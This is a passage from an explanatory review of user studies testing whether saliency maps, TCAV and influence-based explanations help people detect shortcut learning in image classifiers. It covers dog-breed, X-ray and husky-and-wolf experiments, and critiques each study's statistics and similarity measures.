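The user study used a different network and a harder task, telling ten dog breeds apart. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each question, they saw photographs of four breeds with the model's labels and heat maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

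In the training pictures for the spurious model, each breed had its own background: a canyon for beagles, blue sky for Chihuahuas, snow for Great Pyrenees. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the model presumably labeled them correctly, giving participants no reason to object.

| Map | Normal model: median | Normal model: mean | Spurious model: median | Spurious model: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
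| Gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

Participants also gave a reason for each rating, either from a list or in their own words. For the spurious model, Adebayo and colleagues report that a majority said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The labels on their chart of reasons stop at 40%, so "majority" may mean the most common reason rather than more than half. Some participants still recommended the model. The researchers conclude that people may not make reliable decisions even when a map can reveal a shortcut.

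That summary describes the spread in the ratings fairly, but it understates how well two of the maps worked. A median of 2 means at least half of the ratings were 1 or 2, which most companies would take as advice not to sell the model. The average rating fell by 1.5 points with gradient maps and by 1.8 with SmoothGrad, even though the model's labels looked fine.

The study had no group without maps, so the pasted backgrounds themselves could have lowered the ratings. This is less likely because the backgrounds should have lowered the ratings with integrated gradients maps too, but with those maps the spurious model scored about 0.2 points higher than the normal one. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps probably did help people doubt the model. In the 2022 follow-up, Adebayo and colleagues added the missing control group and told only some participants about possible shortcuts.

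With integrated gradients, participants were equally unsure about the sound model and the faulty one. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the researchers used a black reference, so dark fur would have scored close to zero. A map that leaves out much of the dog could look wrong even for a sound model. The choice of method decided whether people could tell the two models apart, and a user with only one kind of map would have no way of knowing whether it was a good one.

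Some participants who noticed the misplaced map may have recommended the model because they thought customers would photograph dogs in similar places, or that the map was wrong and not the model. The study didn't ask them to name the shortcut, so "did not highlight what I expected" could mean anything from clearly suspecting the backgrounds to being puzzled by a blurry picture.

Participants also judged three other defects. One model had learned from random labels, another had lost the trained values in its last layer, and a sound model had to label breeds it had never seen. People rejected these far more firmly, with median ratings of 1 or 2 for the random labels, but mainly, they said, because the labels were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues emphasise this in their summary, writing that participants failed to identify defective models using the maps. But testers didn't need a map to detect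 these three defects, because a wrong label, such as "Saint Bernard" for a pug, was enough evidence. Only the trial with the spurious model tested what maps add when the labels look right.

Adebayo and colleagues note that people may have relied on the labels because the task used dogs, and most people can recognise a pug. They say it is unclear what people would do when they can't judge the labels. Someone without medical training, for instance, could not see that a diagnosis was wrong and would have to rely mostly on the map, but would also find it harder to say where the map should have been bright.

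The test was also easier than ordinary use, because every picture showing the spurious model at work contained the shortcut. In ordinary use, as Delzer and Bender point out, only some pictures may contain it, and a user may have to read a great many heat maps before ruling out a shortcut.

### Predicting what the network will recognise

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, did include a control group, but they studied a different task, with no planted shortcut. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, had to predict whether a network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar examples and saw how the network had classified them. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples, but not of the new photograph.

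People with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (*p* = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The people with maps were no more confident.

Even 60.7% is below the 71% that someone would have scored by answering "yes" every time. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, including four that didn't contain it. Participants didn't know this proportion, but the examples suggested a similar one, since the network had reported the animal in 9 of every 12.

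People had most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be right far more often than it was. People who saw the maps predicted 49.2% of false detections and 43.8% of misses. Since the groups were the same size, the figures without maps must have been about 45% and 30%. The maps made hardly any difference for correct detections, so their small benefit seems to have come mostly from helping people predict misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to compare kinds of outcome, so this is only a hint.

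The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was using. Among people who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map could highlight, such as legs, ears or an outline, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. People with maps mentioned the background and colour less often. The researchers had not established which features the network used, so this could be a gain or a loss. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may draw attention away from properties of the whole picture, such as contrast or lighting.

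Later studies have also had mixed results. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of such maps, 47 of which compared them with having no explanation. Of these, 55.3% found a benefit on some measure, 29.8% found a harm and 70.2% found no effect. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes. Most of the 68 studies tested other tasks, such as classifying images or predicting a model's answers. By Müller's count, only three asked people to report whether a model relied on an irrelevant feature, and two asked whether they would recommend the model.

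## The 2022 study of users who were not told the shortcut

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether explanations help people find a shortcut they have not been told about. They planted shortcuts in classifiers for X-rays and dog photographs, compared the heat maps of faulty and sound models, and asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among users who were not told about the shortcut, those who saw heat maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 out of 5, and those who saw no explanation gave it 4. The researchers conclude that the maps are ineffective against unknown shortcuts. That is fair if an effective map must make people reject the model, but the ratings also suggest that the maps made people somewhat warier of the faulty model and not of the sound one.

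Conflicting results prompted the study. Heat maps had become known for exposing shortcuts in cases such as the wolf and horse classifiers, but people in user studies had struggled to use them to find faults. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that explanations had often succeeded because the researchers already knew or suspected the shortcut. This fits the wolf classifier and the COVID-19 models, but not the horse classifier, where the copyright tag came as a surprise.

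The study's motivating example is an engineer who receives a finished network for grading arthritis in knee X-rays and has to decide whether it is fit for use. The network relies on a hospital tag that the engineer knows nothing about.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

The researchers used three tasks. The first was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty, with 12,282 training pictures. The second was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, with 5,778 training pictures. The third was to tell ten dog breeds apart.

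For each task they prepared three shortcuts: a small tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They classed the tag and the stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible. They added a shortcut to the training pictures of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty or the knees with grade 2 arthritis, and trained a network on the result.

They then ran an edit test on every model and calculated its spurious score, the share of pictures that the model switched to the shortcut's class once the shortcut was added. Suppose a model gives 160 hands some label other than "pre-puberty", and the researchers paste the tag onto all of them. If the model now labels 144 of them "pre-puberty", its score is 144/160, or 0.90, and it counts as spurious because the score is above 0.85. To count as normal, a hand model had to score below 0.1 for all 15 combinations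 of the three shortcuts and five classes.

These thresholds leave out every model in between, such as the melanoma network that relied partly on ink. The study's shortcut models therefore all depend very heavily on the shortcut, which should make the fault easier to detect. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their check for "normal" models rules out only the three planted shortcuts. A participant who distrusted a normal model might have had a good reason that the researchers did not know about.

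### Four ways of comparing maps

Before involving any users, the researchers compared maps by computer from gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, the methods that had done best in their 2020 test with swapped backgrounds. Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which gives cleaner-looking maps.

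They scored each pair of maps with the structural similarity index, which they had also used in 2020. As a rule of thumb, they considered similarity weak from 0.2 to 0.4, moderate from 0.5 to 0.7 and high above 0.75. The "ideal map" in this table marks only the shortcut.

| Measure | Map | Compared with | What a high value should mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, picture with shortcut | Ideal map | The map reveals the shortcut |
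| Cause for concern | Spurious model, picture without shortcut | Normal model, same picture | Nothing looks wrong |
| False alarm | Normal model, picture with shortcut | Spurious model, same picture | A sound model looks faulty |
| False alarm against ideal | Normal model, picture with shortcut | Ideal map | A sound model looks faulty |

The name "cause for concern" is confusing, because a high value means that the map gives the user no cause for concern. The researchers trained five models of each kind from different random starting points and averaged the results. For the tag, they got these values:

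| Task | Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
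| | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Known-signal detection scores range from 0.47 to 0.88, so the spurious models' heat maps look at least moderately like a map of the tag alone. Adebayo and colleagues take this to mean that the maps can confirm a visible shortcut when the user already knows about it and picks a picture that contains it.

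For the blur, the values are only 0.13 to 0.35, and the researchers conclude that even someone who knows about the blur would have trouble detecting it from the maps. However, another table in the appendix, for the hand models with the blur, has a row that appears to measure the same thing under a label the paper does not define. The values in that row run from 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper does not explain the difference.

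### False alarms

The researchers emphasise that every value in the last column of the tag table is above 0.4. This means the heat maps also highlight the tag for sound models, which do not use it.

In the table, known-signal detection and the last column use the same ideal map, the first for faulty models and the second for sound ones. If a bright tag on the map were good evidence of a shortcut, the faulty models should score much higher. They lead by 0.09 to 0.21 for hands, 0.01 to 0.13 for knees, and at most 0.07 for dogs. With gradient maps for dogs, the sound models score higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. A user who saw a bright tag on one of those dog maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

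The similarity index may exaggerate the problem. An ideal map is dark everywhere except at the tag, so any mostly dark map matches it over most of its area. This would raise the scores in both columns and could hide a difference that a person would see at once. Still, the caption test had already suggested that printed letters attract relevance whether or not a network uses them. *Feature salience* (2026), a study with watermarks, similarly attributes explanations to how much a feature stands out, not to how informative it is for the task.

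### Whether faulty models give themselves away

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may well be looking at pictures without one. The cause-for-concern measure simulates this situation, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude from its results that the maps do not reveal a tag or stripe the user doesn't already know about.

Their numbers don't support this conclusion for three of the four methods. Gradient maps have similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42, and SmoothGrad and integrated gradients fall in the same range. On the researchers' own scale, this is weak similarity or barely above it, so the maps of normal and spurious models differ considerably even when the picture has no tag. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, produces maps that are much alike for the two kinds of model.

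The likely reason for that exception is that guided backpropagation depends so little on what a network's upper layers have learned that it tends to give similar maps for any two networks. Adebayo's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2022), describes resetting the upper layers of a trained network to random values, which hardly changed the method's maps. Yet the same method had the best known-signal scores in the tag table, and Adebayo takes this as a warning that a method's usefulness may depend on the task.

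However, the low values for the other methods don't prove that the tag caused the difference. Two sound networks trained from different random starting points can also produce different maps, especially speckled ones such as gradient maps. If two normal models also scored about 0.37, the measure would be picking up ordinary variation between training runs. To rule this out, the study needed to compare normal models with each other. The researchers had enough models to do this, with five of each kind, but they report no such figure.

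The blur results give some reason to suspect this. For the same three methods, cause for concern ranges from 0.22 to 0.38 for the blur, and is lower than for the tag in all nine combinations of method and task. If a low value meant that a fault was easy to notice, the blur would be easier to notice than the tag, which contradicts the rest of the study.

In 11 of the 12 rows, the maps of sound and faulty models were more alike on pictures with the tag than on pictures without it. This is odd, because the tag is where the two kinds of model differ most. Perhaps the tag attracts relevance on both maps and so makes them more similar. Adebayo and colleagues note that false-alarm values are usually higher than cause-for-concern values, and infer that the maps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to reveal a defect. That does not follow, because a low cause-for-concern value is the favourable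 result.

Even if the shortcut did cause the differences on untagged pictures, the engineer could not use them, because measuring them requires both a faulty model and a sound one, and the engineer has only one model. Speckled maps of hands look much alike, and nothing in them shows where a sound model's speckles would have been. A map also cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* illustrates this with a model that used a planted patch to recognise sheep. Grad-CAM could not expose the patch on a misclassified test picture that did not contain it, so the study traced the error to patches in the training pictures.

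The conclusion that the engineer would miss the tag is therefore probably right, but the cause-for-concern values don't support it. Adebayo describes two ways to proceed when the shortcut is unknown. The engineer can list possible shortcuts and test each one, which works only if the right one is on the list and false alarms are rare. Or the engineer can look at maps of ordinary pictures and hope that something seems wrong.

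Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested visualisation methods on a wider set of faults, such as planted backdoors, by checking whether visualisations of abnormal models differed from those of normal ones. Existing methods detected starkly abnormal models but did poorly on subtler faults. They also often failed to identify the pictures that triggered the abnormal behaviour, such as those with a spurious cue, which an engineer with thousands of pictures would need help finding.

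### Concepts and influential training pictures

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation and also gave them to participants in the user study. One was TCAV, which measures how a network responds to a concept the user names. For the hand X-rays, the natural concepts were six regions a radiologist inspects, including the finger joints and the wrist.

When the researchers added the planted shortcut as a concept, TCAV detected the faulty models' reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. When they compared only the six medical concepts, they found no significant difference between normal and faulty models. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but a user who never thought of testing for tags would have had no clear warning. TCAV did better than heat maps on false alarms, since it did not show the normal models relying on the planted shortcuts.

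A program could in principle suggest the concepts. The researchers tried the segmentation step of ACE, a method that cuts pictures into pieces and treats groups of similar pieces as concepts. This step isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they examined and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The remaining kind of explanation shows the user the training pictures that most influenced an answer. For a test picture *t* and a training picture *i*, the influence is

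*I*(*t*, *i*) = −∇ℓ(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*i*)

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on a picture, ∇ℓ is the slope of that loss as the model's internal numbers change, and *H* is the curvature of the average training loss. In a model with a single internal number, the slopes might be 2 for the test picture and 3 for the training picture, with a curvature of 4. The influence is −(2 × 3)/4 = −1.5. The minus sign means giving the training picture more weight would reduce the loss on the test picture, so the training picture supports the model's answer. Large networks have millions of internal numbers, which makes *H* very hard to handle, so the researchers calculated influence using simpler models they had trained to imitate the networks.

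When a spurious model was given a picture with the tag, more of the training pictures ranked as most influential also had tags. But a user would have to choose a tagged picture and then notice what the results had in common. A popular quality check measures how many of the most influential pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. This share went up for the spurious models, so Adebayo and colleagues warn that the check could give people false confidence in a faulty model.

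### How 200 people rated the models

For the user study, the researchers used dog breeds again. Of the 200 participants, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 had major familiarity with the subject, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none.

The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible shortcuts. Participants saw a model's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or no explanation. They then used the 2020 study's 5-point scale to rate how likely they were to recommend deploying the model, and gave their reasons. The table shows the median ratings, with a dagger marking those that the researchers report as statistically significant.

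| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4† | 4† | 3† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3 | 3† | 2† |
| Influential training pictures | 3† | 3 | 3† | 3 |
| None (control group) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues report that blinded participants did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any method, and that among informed participants, only those using TCAV rejected it. Both findings match the medians if rejection means a median below 3.

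But users can rate a model lower without rejecting it. Blinded users gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation, against 4 in the control group. With influential pictures, the normal model's rating also fell to 3, so these users seem to have become more suspicious in general. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the normal model's median stayed at 4, so blinded users rated the spurious model a point below it, while the control group gave both models a 4.

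We would expect this pattern if SmoothGrad helped a little. It also fits the results of a repeat of the husky and wolf test that used control groups, in which some heat maps helped people, better than the paper's headline does. But a little help may not be enough for a hospital or company. A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, so a manager who received such ratings would have no clear advice to withdraw the model.

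A median also doesn't show how the ratings were split. The median of 25 ratings would be 3 if every user rated a model 3, but also if 12 rated it 1 and 13 rated it 3. In the second case, nearly half of the users would have firmly rejected the model, and in a team, one person who spots the tag and explains the problem may be enough to alert the others. The participants gave reasons for their ratings, but the paper does not report how many named the shortcut, which shortcut the faulty dog model used, or how many of the photographs contained it.

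### What the hint changed

Telling users about possible shortcuts made surprisingly little difference to how they judged the models with heat maps. With SmoothGrad, the median ratings were 4 for the normal model and 3 for the spurious one, with or without the hint. This fits poorly with the paper's guidance that explanations can identify a visible shortcut if the user knows about it in advance. The map comparisons support that guidance for pictures with a tag, but the SmoothGrad users who got the hint did not reject the spurious model.

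Among TCAV users, the hint lowered the spurious model's median from 3 to 2, which took it into the range of rejection, but it also lowered the normal model's median from 4 to 3. The gap between the two models stayed at one point. Judging by the medians alone, the hint made TCAV users stricter with both models and no better at telling them apart. If they had been more generous to models in general from the start, the spurious model might not have seemed rejected, even with the same gap.

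In the control group, informed participants rated the spurious model 4 and the normal one 3. They could judge the models only by their predictions, and a Clever Hans classifier can look better than a sound one on pictures that contain its shortcut. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, according to the thesis, the dog-breed model that relied on backgrounds labelled 99.1% of such pictures correctly, while the normal model labelled 91.0% of ordinary pictures correctly. Something similar may have happened in the 2022 user study, but the paper does not give the accuracy of the models used.

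In the same 2020 study, the median for the faulty model with SmoothGrad was 2, compared with 3 in the 2022 study. The 2020 shortcut was a whole landscape behind every dog, and most participants had experience with machine learning. In 2022, the planted shortcuts went with only one class, and a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with the field. The two results don't conflict, but a description like "heat maps with SmoothGrad" can leave out these differences in shortcuts and participants.

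### How firm the ratings are

The researchers compared the mean rating in each condition with that of the control group. For each model, they also ran an analysis of variance, which checks whether several groups differ by more than chance would explain, and then a Tukey–Kramer test to find which pairs differ. These tests are sensible choices, but the paper reports no p-values or test statistics, and its appendix adds only box plots and background information on the participants.

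The daggers are hard to interpret without those figures. They presumably mark differences from the control group, since no control rating has one. But the blinded SmoothGrad users' median of 4 for the normal model has a dagger, and the control group's median is also 4. This is not necessarily a mistake, because two groups can have the same median and different means. But readers can't tell whether SmoothGrad made people rate the normal model higher or lower. If it lowered their ratings, general suspicion could explain part of the spurious model's lower rating after all.

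The number of people behind each median is missing too. The researchers describe a mixed design, in which participants judged more than one condition but not all of them. If the 200 people were divided evenly among the eight combinations of explanation and hint, and each person rated both models, every median would rest on 25 ratings. If each of the 16 medians came from separate people, it would rest on 12 or 13. The median of 25 ratings is the 13th when they are sorted, so one person choosing 3 instead of 4 can move it by a full point. The daggers suggest that the differences in the table may be larger and more reliable than that, but only the full distributions could confirm it.

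### A reply: information that people may not see

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues challenged the study's measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argued that similarity scores are hard to interpret and impossible to compare across different kinds of explanation. They proposed testing instead whether a program could learn to tell the explanations of faulty models from those of sound ones.

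1. Choose a shortcut and train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that do not.
2. Take 70 models of each kind and make explanations of their answers. Label each explanation "spurious" or "not spurious".
3. Train a second program, the detector, to predict that label from a single explanation.
4. Test the detector on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind, using new pictures.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. The idea comes from information theory. For a perfectly trained detector,

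average loss = 1 − *D*

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two sets of explanations differ. If they are indistinguishable, *D* is 0 and the detector is left with one full bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. If they never overlap, *D* is 1 and no uncertainty remains. Real detectors were rarely good enough for this equation to hold, so the researchers settled on accuracy.

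They used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and faint random noise over the whole picture. For heat maps made with integrated gradients, the detector achieved these accuracies:

| Collection | Shortcut | All pictures | Shortcut's class, shortcut absent | Other classes, shortcut absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
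| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 83.7% | 59.0% |
| | Stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% | 68.9% |
| | Noise | 71.7% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Stripe | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| | Noise | 98.7% | 100% | 98.4% |

The last two columns show that the detector could often recognise a faulty model from a picture that did not contain the shortcut, and on 3dshapes it almost always could. Cardozo and colleagues say the maps from unrelated classes in 3dshapes show no obvious sign that a person could use. With training pictures ranked by influence, the detector's accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 88.7%. Explanations based on concepts did worst, at 56.9% to 74.4%.

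This supports the suspicion that the cause-for-concern measure was a poor guide. Its values on these maps were 0.81 to 0.88, which count as high similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' scale, although the detector could tell the maps apart. In a separate toy test, Cardozo and colleagues compared artificial "ideal" heat maps, designed to reveal the shortcut, with maps of pure noise. Cause for concern was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. The detector scored 82.3% on the ideal maps and 51.2% on the noise.

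The noise result is less damaging to the 2022 study than it appears. Adebayo and colleagues had measured the similarity of two random images too, and got less than 0.00023. Both teams used the structural similarity index, but the index depends on a setting for the range of brightness. For two unrelated noise maps with equal means and a standard deviation of σ, it is about

*C* / (2σ² + *C*), with *C* usually set to (0.03 × range)²

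For pixels with a standard deviation of 0.3, the index is about 0.005 if the program is set to a range of 1, and about 0.997 if it is set to 255, as for ordinary image files. Different settings could therefore explain the contradiction, but neither paper gives enough detail to confirm this. The two studies' values should not be compared directly.

The reply doesn't overturn the human result, because it involved no human participants. The detector also had a great advantage over a blinded user, because it learned from labelled maps of 140 models, half of which relied on the shortcut it would later have to detect. The shortcut was an "unknown" spurious correlation, as the paper's subtitle puts it, only in the sense that nobody described it to the detector. The engineer with the knee X-rays has one model and no labelled examples. Anyone who could train 100 models to rely on a hospital tag would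 already know about the tag and could run an edit test.

It is also unclear what the detector learned. It did better with real maps on 3dshapes than with ideal ones on the toy task, and it succeeded even on pictures that contained no shortcut, so it must have used other clues. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut for one class changes how a model processes unrelated classes. The detector may instead have recognised that models had been trained on different pictures, whether or not the difference was harmful. Testing it on two groups of shortcut-free models, trained on slightly different pictures, would have shown whether it could tell those apart too.

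Cardozo and colleagues themselves say that the information is often imperceptible to people and call for new methods to extract it. Their findings are therefore compatible with blinded users failing to reject a faulty model. A detector would become useful to the engineer if it could recognise shortcuts that were absent from its training data. One could check this by training it only on models that rely on the square and testing it on models that rely on the stripe, but the paper reports no such test.

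## The husky and wolf test repeated with control groups

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the husky and wolf test with the control groups that the 2016 experiment lacked. Participants studied a biased classifier's answers on a few photographs, then predicted its answers on new ones. In the last round, participants who had seen Grad-CAM heat maps got 84.1% of the predictions right, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no heat maps and 61.4% for those who had seen maps unrelated to the model.

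This is the best controlled evidence that heat maps can help people work out a shortcut they haven't been told about. But the benefit depended on the method and the task. Maps helped somewhat with a leaf classifier and not at all with a fox classifier.

### Predicting the model as a measure of understanding

Someone who knows that a classifier relies on snow can predict its answer for a husky on snow. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its answers on new inputs, and they measure how well people understand it by the share of predictions that are correct. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It distinguishes forward simulation (predicting the answer to an input) from counterfactual simulation (seeing the answer to an input, then predicting the answer after the input is altered). The husky and wolf test uses forward simulation.

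Scoring people's predictions is more objective than asking them whether an explanation was good. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) found no sign that students' ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them in counterfactual tests.

A prediction test can still mislead if people see the explanation while they predict, because it may give the answer away. A LIME explanation, for instance, can include the probability that the model gives to each label. If the model is usually right, people can also predict its answers well just by recognising the animal. Hase and Bansal therefore hid the explanations during the test and used equal numbers of the model's right and wrong answers.

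"Evaluating Explainable AI" tested whether five kinds of explanation helped 32 students predict a model's output. The models either classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes from tables of personal data. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points, but no method clearly helped with the reviews.

Colin and colleagues objected that these students had studied the same examples first without explanations and then with them. Practice alone could have improved the second score. The 2016 husky test had the same weakness. Colin and colleagues avoided it by putting each person in only one condition.

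### Three rounds of study and prediction

The researchers recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks. After screening, they analysed data from 723, of whom 242 did the husky and wolf task. These 242 were split into eight groups of about 30. Six groups saw heat maps, each from a different attribution method, and the other two were controls.

1. Participants practised on an easier example and took a quiz on the instructions. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either.
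2. They studied five photographs with the model's answers. The heat-map groups also saw a map for each photograph.
3. They predicted the model's answers on seven new photographs without maps. They could still look back at the five they had studied.
4. They repeated the second and third steps twice with new photographs.

Each round also included a photograph that participants had just studied. Anyone who answered incorrectly for that photograph had probably not been paying attention, so the researchers excluded them too.

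One control group saw only the photographs and the model's answers. The other also saw a map of the areas that naturally catch the eye in each photograph. A program calculated this map from the photograph alone, so it contained no information about the model. If an extra picture makes people look more carefully, this group should also have improved.

For the husky and wolf task, the researchers used an Inception network and a biased set of photographs similar to the one from 2016. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so a participant who always predicted the real animal would have scored 50%. These mistakes also made the shortcut easier to find without a heat map than in 2016, when the model got only two of the ten photographs wrong.

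Colin and colleagues call their measure utility. After *K* study photographs,

utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. Across the three rounds, people got 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% right with Grad-CAM, an average of 82.5%. Without maps, they got 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. The overall utility is 82.5 / 61.6, or 1.34.

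Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible utility score depends on people's average accuracy without maps. It is 1.62 (100 / 61.6) for huskies and wolves and 1.33 (100 / 75.2) for the leaves. Even a perfect explanation of the leaf classifier would therefore score slightly lower than Grad-CAM did on the wolves.

### How Grad-CAM works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which look for patterns in small areas of a picture and combine them into larger patterns. The last convolutional layer contains many feature maps, each a small grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern, such as fur or a snowy texture, appears at each position.

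Grad-CAM first measures how much each feature map matters to the answer:

αₖ = average of ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ over all positions in the grid

Here *S* is the score for the chosen class, such as "wolf", and *A*ₖ is the *k*th feature map. The weight αₖ is positive if strengthening the pattern would raise the score. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps at each position and replaces negative totals with zero:

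heat = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · *A*ₖ)

Suppose the grid has only two positions, top and bottom. The fur pattern has a strength of 3 at the top and 1 at the bottom, with a weight of −0.2 for "wolf". The snow pattern has a strength of 0 at the top and 4 at the bottom, with a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum is −0.6 at the top, which becomes zero, and 1.8 at the bottom, so the map highlights the bottom.

A program then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was only 14 by 14. Grad-CAM therefore produces smooth patches instead of the speckles of a gradient map, but it can't show fine detail.

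In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. The network did well on other pictures from the search but was only 82% accurate on the final test. The heat maps highlighted faces and hair, and the network often labelled female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

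The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. This supports their diagnosis, although the mistakes alone also suggested a gender bias. The paper doesn't report whether people could have found the bias without the maps.

### The benefit for huskies and wolves

A dagger in this table marks a utility score that Colin and colleagues report as significantly better than with no explanation. They used Tukey's test, which corrects for the number of comparisons.

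| What people saw | Husky and wolf, last round | Utility: husky and wolf | Utility: leaves | Utility: foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated map | 61.4% | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
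| Occlusion | 78.1% | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For huskies and wolves, the p-value was below 0.001 for Grad-CAM, 0.01 for occlusion and 0.034 for SmoothGrad. The researchers repeated the 2016 task but didn't test LIME, the method used in 2016. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time, is the closest of the six tested methods to LIME.

In the last round, people with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted an average of 5.9 out of 7 answers, compared with 4.4 for people without maps. Both groups had the same amount of practice, so practice can't explain the difference. Simply seeing a map can't explain it either, since the unrelated maps didn't help.

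Colin and colleagues go further and suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the group with unrelated maps averaged 3 percentage points lower than the group without maps. The evidence for this is weak. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the task in *VisionLogic* and found that scores within a group typically had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If that also held in the original study, the difference between two groups of 30 would have a standard error of about 5 points. Grad-CAM's 21-point improvement is much larger than that, but a 3-point drop could easily be chance.

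Geng and colleagues also note that researchers in earlier studies of this kind had not checked the assumptions behind their statistical tests. In their own data, many people scored close to 100%, which skewed the distributions, so Geng and colleagues used rank-based tests instead. This is a reason for caution about SmoothGrad's p-value of 0.034, but it's unlikely to change the conclusion about Grad-CAM.

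High prediction scores suggest that participants learned to use the background, but nobody asked them to name the shortcut. Some may have followed a rougher rule, such as "bright pictures are wolves". Participants also didn't judge whether the model was fit for use, and they saw only its answers, not the correct ones. Someone might predict a snow detector's answers perfectly and still see nothing wrong with it, particularly if they couldn't tell a husky from a wolf.

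The participants also knew that their job was to work out what drove the model's answers. An engineer checking a classifier that seems to work may not be looking for a hidden rule.

Finally, nobody in the husky and wolf task judged a sound model, so the study couldn't measure how often the maps lead people to think that a sound model uses snow. Prediction offers some protection against such false alarms, because people who wrongly think that a model uses snow will make wrong predictions about it.

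### Leaves and foxes

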